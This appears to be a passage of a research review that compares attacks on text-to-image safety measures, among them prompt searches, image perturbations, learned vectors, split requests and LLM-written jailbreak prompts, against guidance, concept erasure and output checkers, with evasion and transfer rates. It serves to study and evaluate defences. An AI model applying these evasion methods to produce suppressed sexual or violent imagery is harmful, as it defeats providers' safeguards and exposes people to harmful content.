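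Concept Inversion could offset guidance with a learned vector, which outside users can't enter in a text box. An adapter also gives them something closer to that attack, because it turns an uploaded image into vectors, and the image's pixels can be changed in small steps. How close is unknown, because nobody has run the image attacks discussed below against negative guidance.

Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, which redraws a masked part of a picture, feeds the rest of the picture to the network along with the latent, so the picture influences all three predictions. If it adds the same amount $a$ to each, simplified SLD gives $e_0 + a + s(e_p - e_S)$. The picture's contribution is added once and isn't multiplied by the guidance scale. If the prompt has a concept component of 0, the push is $-7.5$, and the picture would have to contribute 7.5 to cancel it.

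That calculation favours guidance, but it assumes the text has the same effect for every picture. If the picture largely determines what the network draws in the masked region, the three predictions will be almost identical and the push will shrink towards zero.

*Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025) provides indirect evidence on this question. Its attack, PReMA, keeps a harmless prompt fixed and changes only the picture to be edited, using gradients through the model to make the redrawn region resemble a target picture. With sexual target pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, two detectors flagged 62 per cent of the results on average under the prompt used to optimise the picture, and between 57 and 62 per cent under four prompts not used in the optimisation.

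The wording of the prompt thus hardly mattered for these pictures, and the wording of a safety concept might not matter much either. This is only weak evidence, because a safety concept names the content, unlike a harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues did not include negative guidance in their main experiments.

PReMA also depends heavily on access to the model. Pictures made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a 45 per cent success rate on version 2.0, but pictures made on Kandinsky 2.2, which is from a different model family, had only an 11 per cent success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Keeping a model private therefore reduces the risk from this attack but does not remove it.

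### Evading guidance and evading an output checker

Most attacks that use pictures target the output checker, which papers often discuss together with guidance as a single set of safeguards. Guidance fails if the finished picture contains the suppressed concept, and the checker fails if it passes that picture. An attacker who puts more of the concept into the picture does better against guidance but also gives the checker more to detect.

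In *Mirage* (October 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues hide a target in a harmless picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The picture enters through an image-prompt adapter, and the text prompt stays unchanged. They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 2.2, each behind one of three output checkers, without access to the checkers' internals.

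The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attempt counts as a success if the picture passes the checker and matches the target closely enough.

| Attack success rate | Built-in checker | Image classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is a picture, steering the content only | 4.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Target is a picture, full attack | 79.5% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| Target is a text description, steering the content only | 40% | 18% | 12% |
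| Target is a text description, full attack | 84% | 80% | 84% |

When the attack only steered the model towards the target, the checkers blocked most of the resulting pictures. The full attack adds steps aimed at the checkers, and these account for most of its success. Shi and colleagues did not test negative guidance. The model they tested without a checker had no other protection, so their results don't directly show whether a picture of this kind would get past SLD.

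Studies of evading negative guidance count flagged pictures as successes, while studies of evading an output checker count those it passes. PReMA's 62 per cent is based on flagged pictures. One of the two detectors used was Stable Diffusion's own output checker, so many of those pictures would not have reached the user.

When Wang and colleagues switched that checker on, only 12 per cent of the pictures with sexual targets and 42 per cent of those with disturbing targets both passed it and contained the content. After they changed the attack to fool the checker as well, the rates rose to 74 and 88 per cent. Six people judged these pictures, because a picture designed to fool a classifier may also fool the automatic detector used to score the attack.

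### MMA-Diffusion and its one test of SLD

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines a text attack with an image attack. The text attack targets the prompt filter, which rejects requests containing forbidden words before the model generates an image, and the image attack targets the output checker. Neither was designed to evade negative guidance, but Yang and colleagues did test the text attack against SLD.

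The text search starts from an explicit target prompt and looks for a different string that has nearly the same embedding but contains none of a list of sensitive words. It needs the text encoder but not the denoising network. The targets were 1,000 web-dataset captions that a classifier had scored above 0.99 for adult content. The strings were optimised for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then tried on SLD at its Medium setting, without being adapted to the guidance.

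The table gives averages over three detectors. A prompt had to produce a flagged image and pass a simple word filter. The comparison set is about 1,000 sexual prompts from I2P.

| Attack success rate | SD 1.5 | SLD Medium |
|---|---|---|
| I2P prompts, one image | 36.6% | 16.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion, one image | 67.5% | 53.4% |
| I2P prompts, any of four images | 61.3% | 33.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion, any of four images | 83.4% | 76.7% |

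With one image per prompt, SLD cut the rate by 55 per cent for I2P prompts but by only 21 per cent for MMA-Diffusion prompts. The word filter should affect both columns of a row in much the same way, so it does not explain this difference. The filter does make the I2P rows look weaker than the MMA-Diffusion rows, because the MMA-Diffusion search avoids sensitive words and I2P does not.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to SLD's fixed list of sensitive words, most of which their prompts avoid. But SLD compares noise predictions, not words as a word filter would. The search deliberately makes the embedding resemble that of an explicit prompt, so the noise prediction should still contain the concept. It is at least as plausible that the prompts match or outweigh the safety concept as that they avoid it, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how close the predictions were.

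MMA-Diffusion does not report how often the original explicit captions got past SLD at Medium, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. If those captions did about as well, the search would have hidden an already successful request from the word filter without making it better at evading guidance. The paper also does not test Strong or Max. The result is therefore good evidence that Medium is weak against disguised explicit requests, but little evidence about stronger guidance. Later studies nevertheless use MMA-Diffusion prompts as a standard test of many protections, including guided models.

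MMA-Diffusion's image attack applies to image editing. It makes small changes to the uploaded picture so that the output checker passes the finished edit, and it needs full access to the checker. On about 60 pictures, with human judges, 79 per cent of single attempts got past Stable Diffusion's built-in checker. The same pictures got past two other checkers, which the attack had not been optimised against, in only 24 and 15 per cent of attempts. Combining the altered pictures with disguised prompts succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts against the built-in checker. Yang and colleagues did not test the image attack on SLD, so MMA-Diffusion's SLD result comes from text alone.

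### Splitting a request between picture and text

A user can also split a request between a picture and a text prompt so that neither looks harmful enough to block. *MPDA* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack. A language model separates the harmless parts of a request from the rest, and the image generator draws the harmless parts first. The attacker then submits that picture with a reworded version of the rest. This can get past a filter that judges each input separately, because the generator combines them.

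They tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which they ran without a filter, and on the commercial services CogView, Wan-T2I and Midjourney. On Midjourney, they also compared the attack with a version that rewrote the whole request as text.

| Midjourney | Violence, text only | Violence, text and picture | Sexual content, text only | Sexual content, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that passed the filters | 82% | 92% | 43% | 83% |
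| Passed and flagged, detector with higher rates | 72% | 72% | 35% | 61% |
| Passed and flagged, detector with lower rates | 62% | 68% | 23% | 36% |

The bottom two rows show the share of requests that passed multiplied by the share of those that a detector judged harmful. The input picture helped a lot with sexual content, where the text filter was strict, but made little difference for violence, where rewritten text already passed most of the time. Among requests that passed, text alone produced harmful pictures more often, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the generator losing details when it combines two inputs.

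They propose a defence that has a vision-language model caption the uploaded picture, adds the caption to the prompt, and checks the combined text. They give no test results for it, and how well it works would depend on how accurate the caption is.

Peng and colleagues did not test negative guidance either. They had no access to the internals of the commercial services, so they could not tell whether any service steers the sampler away from unwanted content. A high pass rate on Midjourney therefore shows that requests often got past its filters, and a harmful picture shows that any other safeguards did not prevent it.

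## Are guided models evaded more often than weight-edited ones?

Researchers have tested most of the text attacks described above on both guided and weight-edited models, which allows some direct comparisons. Neither group is consistently evaded more often. The result depends on the attack, the unwanted concept and the strength of the guidance, and evasion rates vary more within each group than between the two. In studies that include newer weight-edited models, several of which were trained to resist attacks, those models have the lowest evasion rates.

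### The same text in the sampler and in the weights

Hsu and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell on three weight-edited models: ESD, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the cross-attention layers to respond less to the concept's words.

| Evasion rate | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Rise | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
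| No protection | 52.63% | 93.68% | 41 | 60.4% | 96.4% | 36 |
| SLD Medium (guided) | 30.53% | 91.58% | 61 | 34% | 76.4% | 42 |
| SLD Strong (guided) | 12.63% | 61.05% | 48 | 20.8% | 50% | 29 |
| SLD Max (guided) | 2.11% | 42.11% | 40 | 16% | 19.2% | 3 |
| Negative prompt (guided) | 4.21% | 34.74% | 31 | 28% | 80% | 52 |
| ESD (edited) | 12.63% | 35.79% | 23 | 42.4% | 54% | 12 |
| Forget-Me-Not (edited) | 37.89% | 68.42% | 31 | 50.4% | 79.6% | 29 |
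| Ablating Concepts (edited) | 58.95% | 89.47% | 31 | 62% | 97.6% | 36 |

For nudity, the negative prompt has the lowest rate under attack. ESD's rate is higher by one prompt, and SLD at Max is higher than ESD by six. For violence, the gaps are much wider and the order is reversed, with SLD at Max lowest and the negative prompt highest. The ranking on one concept therefore does not predict the ranking on the other.

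The violence columns also contain the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Hsu and colleagues used the same eight-term text as the negative prompt and as the concept for training ESD, so the two protections differ mainly in whether the text acts in the sampler or in the weights. The negative prompt let through 28 per cent of the original prompts and 80 per cent of the searched ones, while ESD let through 42 and 54 per cent. ESD probably let through more of the original prompts because Hsu and colleagues tuned only its cross-attention layers for violence. Gandikota and colleagues had found that this version of ESD works mainly where the prompt names the concept, which I2P prompts seldom do.

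The results for Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts aren't evidence about attacks, even though they look worse than those for almost every guided model. Ablating Concepts generated nudity from the unmodified prompts more often than the unprotected model did. Hsu and colleagues say that neither method removes these concepts effectively and that they included both only for completeness.

The final rate therefore needs to be read beside the rise. The final rate measures how often the tested prompts get through, which is what matters to a provider, and the rise measures what the search added. Ring-A-Bell gained 29 of 95 nudity prompts against each of the negative prompt, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts, although the final rates are 35, 68 and 89 per cent. The rise can mislead too, because a protection that already fails on most prompts has few left to fail on. The gain of 29 equals about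 three quarters of the 39 prompts that Ablating Concepts had handled before the attack, but only about a third of the 91 that the negative prompt had handled.

Even the choice of search algorithm can change which protection fails more often. The negative prompt and ESD had level nudity rates, but a gradient-based search raised the rate for the negative prompt to 57 per cent and lowered the rate for ESD from 36 to 12 per cent.

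### One attack with two opposite results

In the P4D experiments, ESD, a weight-edited model, had a higher evasion rate than any other model, including the guided ones. Chin and colleagues found that P4D's two variants combined succeeded on 66.58 per cent of nudity prompts for ESD.

However, each rate has a different denominator. Chin and colleagues tested each protected model only on the prompts that it had handled before the attack, and ESD had handled far more of them. A better-protected model is therefore tested on more prompts, probably including harder ones. The last column below shows the product of their figures.

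| Nudity | Stable Diffusion version | Prompts handled before the attack | P4D union | Prompts still handled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.4 | 361 | 66.58% | about 121 |
| SLD Max | 1.4 | 204 | 52.66% | about 97 |
| SLD Strong | 1.4 | 112 | 55.29% | about 50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.0 | 209 | 40.98% | about 123 |

The first three rows start from the same I2P prompts and the same unprotected model, so their values in the last column are comparable, and ESD does best. If prompts that got through before the attack also count as successes, as in the earlier recount for SLD at Max, the evasion rate over the shared pool of at least 361 prompts is at least 67 per cent for ESD, 73 for Max and 86 for Strong. This moves ESD from the highest of the three rates to the lowest, while Strong remains easier to evade than Max. The negative prompt can't be ranked with these three because it ran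 on version 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed UnlearnDiffAtk, re-ran P4D, and their results support the recount. They used the same 142 nudity prompts for every protection and did not remove prompts that worked without an attack. P4D succeeded on 69.71 per cent of the prompts for ESD and 77.46 per cent for SLD at Max, the opposite order from the original run.

| Evasion rate | ESD (edited) | Forget-Me-Not (edited) | SLD Max (guided) |
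|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, P4D | 69.71% | 97.89% | 77.46% |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% | 97.89% | 82.39% |
| Violence, P4D | 80.56% | 85.85% | 62.43% |
| Violence, UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.82% | 84.13% | 62.57% |
| Illegal activity, P4D | 85.83% | 88.03% | 81.98% |
| Illegal activity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 85.01% | 86.66% | 82.81% |

Here too, ESD does better than SLD on nudity and much worse on violence, as it did under Ring-A-Bell with SLD at Max. Two different attacks producing the same pattern suggests that it reflects something about the protections. SLD's safety concept includes several terms related to violence, whereas ESD's developers worked mainly on nudity, styles and objects. For illegal activity, the gap under UnlearnDiffAtk is about two points, which could be due to chance.

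Zhang and colleagues also attacked models from which developers had removed a painter's style or an object. They tested only edited models, and the results differ from one another as much as guided and edited models do in other tests. With 50 prompts per case, the attack raised the share of images whose top classifier label was Van Gogh's style from 2 to 32 per cent for ESD, from 12 to 77 for Ablating Concepts and from 62 to 94 for Unified Concept Editing (UCE). For garbage trucks, the share rose from 2 to 24 per cent for ESD and from 40 to 98 for Forget-Me-Not. Chin and colleagues' attack on ESD recovered cars for 57 per cent of prompts and French horns for 73 per cent, again counting only prompts that ESD had handled successfully.

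### Learned vectors

Weight-edited models have the clearest advantage against Concept Inversion, an attack that learns a vector instead of searching for text. Pham and colleagues measured how often a classifier recognised the suppressed concept, first when the prompt named it and then when the prompt used the learned vector. Selective Amnesia, in the last row, trains a model to replace the concept with a chosen substitute, such as clowns in place of a named actor, while protecting the rest of what it has learned.

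| Share recognised | Ten objects, named | Ten objects, vector | Two actors, named | Two actors, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt (guided) | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| SLD Medium (guided) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| ESD (edited) | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE (edited) | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts (edited) | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not (edited) | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
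| Selective Amnesia (edited) | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |

After the attack, all five edited models have lower recognition rates for objects than both guided ones. They also start lower, so their advantage disappears when measured by the increase. ESD's rate rises by 60 points, the most of the seven models, and SLD's by 57. For the two actors, Ablating Concepts has a higher rate than both guided models after the attack. The object rates are averages, and individual objects vary widely. After the attack, the classifier recognised French horns in 99 per cent of UCE's pictures and golf balls in 19 per cent.

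The comparison isn't quite even, because Pham and colleagues matched the attack to the protection. They used ordinary textual inversion against the edited models, but included the guidance in the attack's objective for the guided ones. The table also shows SLD only at Medium, the setting that did badly against Ring-A-Bell.

### Can an attacker undo the protection?

The main argument for editing weights is that nobody can switch the edit off, as they can a guidance step. Published evasion rates don't account for this, so they make guidance look better than it is for a model that people download. There, weight-edited models should be compared with the unprotected model. In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, the unprotected model's rates were 53 per cent for ordinary nudity prompts and 94 per cent for ones found by search, against 13 and 36 per cent for ESD. For a hosted service, where users cannot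 switch guidance off, the guided rates in the tables are the relevant ones.

Edited models can be tampered with too. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that revived erased concepts by fine-tuning the edited model on a few samples. Pham and colleagues excluded this method from their own experiment because they consider it a trivial way to undo the erasure. Unlike deleting a guidance step, fine-tuning requires example images and some computation.

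Chin and colleagues argue against editing, suggesting that ESD may only learn to disconnect certain words from unsafe pictures, so that an optimised prompt can still reach them through other words. Their baselines fit this idea. Shuffling the words of a prompt evaded ESD for 11 per cent of prompts, but SLD at Max for 28 per cent. A random string of tokens evaded ESD for about 1 per cent, while a string of the same length optimised by P4D evaded it for 51 per cent. ESD seems to cope well with accidental changes of wording but badly with a directed search.

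Pham and colleagues give more direct evidence that edited models keep the concept. They found that vectors learned on an edited model also make the original Stable Diffusion draw the erased concept. They conclude that erasure mostly moves a concept to different inputs without removing it, and compare the effect to input filtering.

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which words still lead to an erased concept. Its attack, SubAttack, learns a vector for the concept as a weighted sum of existing words' embeddings, with no negative weights, so the words with the largest weights can be read off. For a model that had unlearned churches, these were activities that take place in churches and names from the Bible. SubAttack then removes the vector's direction from every word's embedding and learns another vector from what remains. Chen and colleagues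 use five such vectors, but don't claim that these capture everything the model retains. The attack needs the model's weights and the ability to insert vectors, so it measures what remains in the model rather than what a user could reach through a text box.

Weng and colleagues recovered erased concepts without using words. They took a picture of an object such as an airplane, ran the sampler backwards to find the noisy latent that would lead to it, and started the edited model from that latent. With access to the edited model and an empty prompt, they recovered the object in more than 90 per cent of pictures when the model had not been trained to resist attacks. This is a severe test because the starting latent already contains much of the picture, and they did not run it on a guided model.

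Chin and colleagues also argue that guidance looks safer than it is because it narrows the search. With the guidance off during the search, P4D-N's rate for SLD at Strong was about the same as its 50.65 per cent for ESD, whereas Strong had looked 17 points safer with the guidance on. SLD at Max still looked ten points safer, although the different prompt sets distort that comparison.

### Models trained against attacks

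Developers responded to these results by building attacks into the editing. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin (2025) describes how the developer repeatedly optimises an adversarial embedding that brings the concept back despite earlier edits, then applies the erasure to that embedding as well. These methods edit the model in different ways. According to Kim and Qi, Receler adds small adapters, AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder, and RECE combines adversarial fine-tuning with the direct calculation of new weights that UCE uses. Chen and colleagues also place STEREO in this group.

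*Uni-AdaVD* (2026) compares several of these models with both kinds of fixed-concept guidance. The table gives the paper's nudity rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Ring-A-Bell column averages three versions of the attack.

| Evasion rate | Trained against attacks | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt (guided) | – | 44.98% | 38.90% | 44.26% | 42.32% |
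| SLD (guided) | – | 60.70% | 58.20% | 86.25% | 77.46% |
| ESD (edited) | no | 47.02% | 54.60% | 76.05% | 53.40% |
| Ablating Concepts (edited) | no | 56.89% | 28.80% | 73.24% | 82.76% |
| UCE (edited) | no | 71.93% | 22.10% | 79.23% | 58.15% |
| MACE (edited) | no | 4.21% | 3.40% | 34.56% | 20.65% |
| SalUn (edited) | no | 0.70% | 0.00% | 11.27% | 12.68% |
| RECE (edited) | yes | 10.18% | 13.70% | 64.21% | 49.47% |
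| AdvUnlearn (edited) | yes | 1.05% | 0.20% | 20.42% | 19.72% |
| STEREO (edited) | yes | 4.56% | 1.40% | 13.38% | 12.03% |

Under all four attacks, ESD is evaded more often than the negative prompt and less often than SLD, so whether ESD looks safer than a guided model depends on which guided model it is compared with. AdvUnlearn and STEREO are evaded far less often than both guided methods. They do worst under UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, whose searches can use the protected model itself, but even these attacks succeed at most about 20 per cent of the time.

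AdvUnlearn's result under Ring-A-Bell may be due to its text encoder. Ring-A-Bell optimises its prompts on the standard CLIP encoder, which AdvUnlearn replaces with a fine-tuned one, so the prompts may no longer produce the embeddings that the search aimed for. The same applies to MMA-Diffusion. An attacker with access to the new encoder could repeat the search on it.

Training against attacks can't fully explain low evasion rates. SalUn has the lowest average of the ten without it, and RECE, which has it, still fails for most UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. SalUn changes the weights that matter most for the concept, and MACE uses adapters to erase many concepts at once. A protection can also get a low evasion rate by damaging the model's pictures in general, which the rate does not measure. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes another method that trains against attacks, reports that its edited model is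 less useful overall than the original, even after two measures to limit the damage, and that the attack step nearly doubles the computation of ordinary erasure.

Other results make the advantage look less secure. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports a nudity rate for Receler of 1.4 per cent under Ring-A-Bell and 19.1 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), MMA-Diffusion prompts evade Receler in 56 per cent of cases and ESD in 62 per cent. Either Receler's training covered prompts like Ring-A-Bell's but not MMA-Diffusion's, or the two teams' copies of Receler differ, and the published figures don't show which.

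Receler does better on everyday objects. Weng and colleagues erased each of ten object classes, then generated pictures from plain prompts that named the object and from Ring-A-Bell versions of those prompts. A detector found the object in the following shares of pictures.

| Object found | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
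| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The attack did not raise the rate for Receler but more than doubled it for ESD. Unlike the nudity prompts of Hsu and colleagues, its prompts also did not raise the rate for the unprotected model, because that model already produces an airplane nearly every time a prompt names one.

Small changes in training can also greatly change how often an edited model is evaded. The method in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, which adaptively selects the noise used in erasure training, cut ESD's evasion rate from 76 to 23 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk, but only from 46 to 36 per cent under Ring-A-Bell. Before the change, ESD was evaded slightly less often than EAP, another edited model, under Ring-A-Bell (46 against 53 per cent) and much more often under UnlearnDiffAtk (76 against 22 per cent).

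The two approaches also differ in the time they take. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) times the suppression of ten concepts. SLD needs no preparation but takes more than twice as long per picture as RECE, whose preparation takes as long as generating 600 of its own pictures. On those figures, RECE takes less time overall after 480 pictures. A busy service would pass that number quickly, but it would have to repeat the preparation whenever it changed the list of suppressed concepts. With SLD, it would only need to change the text.

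### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Rates for the same protection under the same attack differ widely between papers, so the studies can't simply be averaged. The table gives the nudity rates for Ring-A-Bell.

| Evasion rate, Ring-A-Bell | Hsu and colleagues | *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* | *Uni-AdaVD* | *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 42% to 92%, by strength | 66.20% | 60.70% | – |
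| ESD | 35.79% | 69.72% | 47.02% | 45.68% |
| UCE | – | 33.10% | 71.93% | – |
| RECE | – | 13.38% | 10.18% | – |

UCE appears about half as easy to evade as SLD in the second column, but easier to evade than SLD in the third. The discrepancy for UCE is even larger under MMA-Diffusion, at 22 per cent in *Uni-AdaVD* and 94 per cent in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection*. Zhang and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce UCE's published results for concepts such as nudity, and tested it only on painting styles.

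Starting prompts account for some of the spread. Hsu and colleagues attacked 95 I2P prompts chosen because they often produced nudity, while the rates in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* are consistent with a set of 142. Chin and colleagues used a separate set for each protection. Results can still differ when papers use similar prompts. *Uni-AdaVD* includes Ring-A-Bell prompts of the same three lengths that Hsu and colleagues used, and its rates for ESD are 17 to 21 points higher than theirs at every length.

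Most studies count a prompt as a success if any of its pictures is unsafe, so generating more pictures per prompt can raise the success rate. Hsu and colleagues generated one picture per prompt and Chin and colleagues three, a difference that could raise a rate of 20 per cent to as much as 49. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses 20 different starting noises and reports a rate over all 4,000 pictures, which avoids the problem but means its figures can't be compared with rates counted per prompt.

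Studies also use different detectors and thresholds. Hsu and colleagues counted a picture if NudeNet found any of four exposed body parts, whereas Chin and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.45 to the score from a NudeNet classifier. Even within a single study, such choices change the measured success rate. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on five weight-edited models and got success rates of 22 to 70 per cent with a nudity detector alone, but 10 to 32 per cent when the picture also had to match the request and look reasonably good. Ring-A-Bell reached 2 to 61 per cent on these models with the detector alone, but never met the stricter rule. In the Van Gogh test by Zhang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD for 32 per cent of prompts if the classifier had to rank the style first, and for 76 per cent if the style only had to be in the top three.

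Even figures in the same table may come from different protocols. In *Uni-AdaVD*, RECE's 64.21 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk matches 61 of 95 prompts but no whole number of prompts out of 142. AdvUnlearn's 20.42 per cent in the same column matches 29 of 142 prompts but no whole number out of 95. Assuming one verdict per prompt, at least some of these figures must come from different prompt sets.

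The row for SLD looks like a mixture too. Its rates for the three Ring-A-Bell versions, 56.84, 64.21 and 61.05 per cent, match to the second decimal the rates Hsu and colleagues measured for SLD at Strong. Its P4D rate of 77.46 per cent matches the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for SLD at Max. If the row does combine two strengths, its average of 70.66 per cent, the worst in the comparison, does not come from any single configuration of SLD and cannot be compared with the average of any edited model.

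## Do the prompts work on other safeguards and newer models?

An attacker who cannot see a hosted model's protection may search for prompts on a copy of another protected model and send them to the service. This works only if the prompts transfer, meaning that they also evade the service's protection. Chin and colleagues measured transfer between the four protected models on which they tested P4D. The table gives their nudity results for P4D-N, the variant that generates a string from scratch.

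| Found on | Works on ESD | Works on SLD Max | Works on SLD Strong | Works on negative prompt | Works on unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
| SLD Max | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% | 55.56% |
| SLD Strong | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
| Negative prompt | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% | 90.48% |

Prompts found on ESD, the weight-edited model, evaded SLD nearly every time, but fewer than one in five prompts found on SLD evaded ESD. The gap was smaller for P4D-K, which inserts tokens into the original prompt, with 91 per cent of prompts transferring from ESD to SLD-Max and 33 per cent from SLD-Max to ESD.

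Chin and colleagues also pooled the P4D-N prompts from all four searches and found that 151 of the 405 (37.28 per cent) worked on every model. At least 99 of these universal prompts must have come from ESD. The percentages in the table fit sets of 196, 90, 57 and 63 prompts, from top to bottom, and at most 16, 10 and 26 prompts in the last three sets can have worked on all four models.

### Why prompts found on ESD transfer best

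The way P4D searches for prompts probably explains much of the asymmetry. For ESD, it compared the edited network with the original one, so every update pushed the prompt towards wording that the edit had failed to suppress. For SLD and the negative prompt, Chin and colleagues ran the search with the guidance off. The prompts in the SLD rows were therefore optimised on the unprotected network, not against ESD's edit, and also got past the guidance when it was restored.

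SLD also runs on the original weights, and a prompt that can make the edited network generate nudity should usually make the original network do so too. ESD doesn't change the CLIP text encoder, so the prompt has the same embedding in both models.

Models don't need to share a text encoder for the prompts to transfer, though. The negative-prompt model was Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a different text encoder, OpenCLIP. Of the prompts found on it, 90 per cent worked on the unprotected version 1.4, and 71 per cent worked on SLD at either strength. Both encoders were trained on captioned web pictures, so they may encode the same odd strings in similar ways.

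The starting prompts also differed, because Chin and colleagues attacked each model only on prompts it had already handled safely. Max had failed on at least 157 of ESD's 361 prompts before any attack. P4D-N discards the original wording but aims at the picture the original prompt produced, so its strings may keep some of that advantage against Max. Starting all four searches from the same prompts would show how much this matters, but Chin and colleagues did not report this test.

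The last column of the table is harder to explain. Prompts found on SLD at Max worked on the unprotected model only 56 per cent of the time, although that model has the same weights and nothing pushing it away from nudity. Luck is an unlikely reason, because when Chin and colleagues re-ran the successful prompts with ten new random seeds each, those found on Max produced an unsafe picture for an average of 9.6 seeds. SLD's push may change the picture in some way that these prompts depend on. Because Max has no warm-up, the push may even add nudity through the early effect that Ban and colleagues described. The unprotected model may also have run under different settings.

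The seed test also makes it less likely that P4D's poor results in the comparison by Cao and colleagues came from tuning its prompts to one starting noise.

### Vectors learned on a protected model

Vectors learned with Concept Inversion on an edited model also transfer to the original. Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that erasure only moves a concept to other inputs, but they show this transfer for only one art style, Van Gogh's, and give no transfer rate.

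A slightly different explanation fits the experiment at least as well. If the edit had moved the style to a new input, the original, unedited model should have drawn something else from that input. It drew Van Gogh's style, so the vector probably already produced that style before the edit. The edit would then have blocked the familiar input but not this vector.

For guided models, transfer to the original is what the arithmetic predicts, and it reveals nothing about erasure because the weights are the same.

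Pham and colleagues also tested whether the vectors behave like ordinary words by prompting the protected models to place the recovered concept in new scenes. These models scored about as well as the original Stable Diffusion on CLIP similarity.

### Closed services

Chin and colleagues tested universal prompts from P4D-K on three other systems in early 2024. The prompts produced nudity 8.77 per cent of the time on DALL-E 3, 30.70 per cent on Midjourney and 56.14 per cent on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. These rates are consistent with a set of 114 prompts. DALL-E 3 refused some of the prompts and kept nudity out of most of the pictures it made. The SDXL rate is not evidence about a commercial provider's safeguards because Stability AI has published the model's weights, although Chin and colleagues counted it as closed.

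These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Sheng and colleagues tested eleven published attacks, which had an average success rate of 65.4 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 74.7 per cent on SDXL. On OpenAI's GPT-image-2, every attack succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Providers seldom disclose which safeguards they run, so none of these rates can be attributed to negative guidance.

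### PromptTune

An attacker can also train a language model to write prompts that transfer. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present PromptTune, which rewrites unsafe requests as readable text. They had a seven-billion-parameter language model write two versions of each request, sent both to a protected image model and scored how closely each picture matched the original request. They fine-tuned the language model to prefer the better version. After training, it writes each prompt in one attempt, without querying the image model again. Even without fine-tuning, the language model took under 4 seconds per prompt, compared with 15 minutes for Ring-A-Bell and 22 for MMA-Diffusion.

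PromptTune tests three filters and two weight-edited models, MACE and SafeGen, but no guidance-based safeguard. The table shows the range of results over three sets of 100 sexual prompts.

| Safeguard and measure | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell | PromptTune, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, share passed | 9–46% | 5–9% | 97–100% |
| Text classifier, share passed | 10–15% | 0% | 70–83% |
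| Image classifier, share passed | 18–53% | 28–30% | 66–85% |
| MACE, match with the request | 0.214–0.258 | 0.186–0.220 | 0.219–0.260 |
| SafeGen, match with the request | 0.224–0.251 | 0.218–0.230 | 0.242–0.263 |

The gains against the word and text filters are large, and much of the improvement comes from using readable text, since Ring-A-Bell's garbled strings never passed the text classifier. The image classifier's rates are harder to interpret because harmless images pass it too.

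For the weight-edited models, the score is the average CLIP similarity between the picture and the original request, not an evasion rate. PromptTune raised this score on MACE by 0.002 to 0.011. When selecting training examples, the attackers counted a picture as a success only if it scored above 0.26. The average on MACE reached that level on only one of the three sets. These results are weak evidence that the attack defeats weight editing.

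A negative prompt would have been awkward to add as a sixth safeguard. Negative prompts rely on classifier-free guidance, and the underlying model, SDXL-Turbo, generates an image in four steps and normally runs without it.

*SC-Pro* (2025) describes taking prompts optimised against Stable Diffusion and its output checker and trying them on SDXL and on SLD at its Medium setting. It measures how often prompts bypass safety checkers, so even the SLD test does not show separately how often the guidance failed.

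### Text encoders other than CLIP

Most of the evidence on adversarial prompts comes from Stable Diffusion models. A 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues attributed this to Stable Diffusion's popularity. By then it had produced about 12 billion images, or 80 per cent of the AI images on the internet. Newer models differ in their text encoders and in how they apply guidance.

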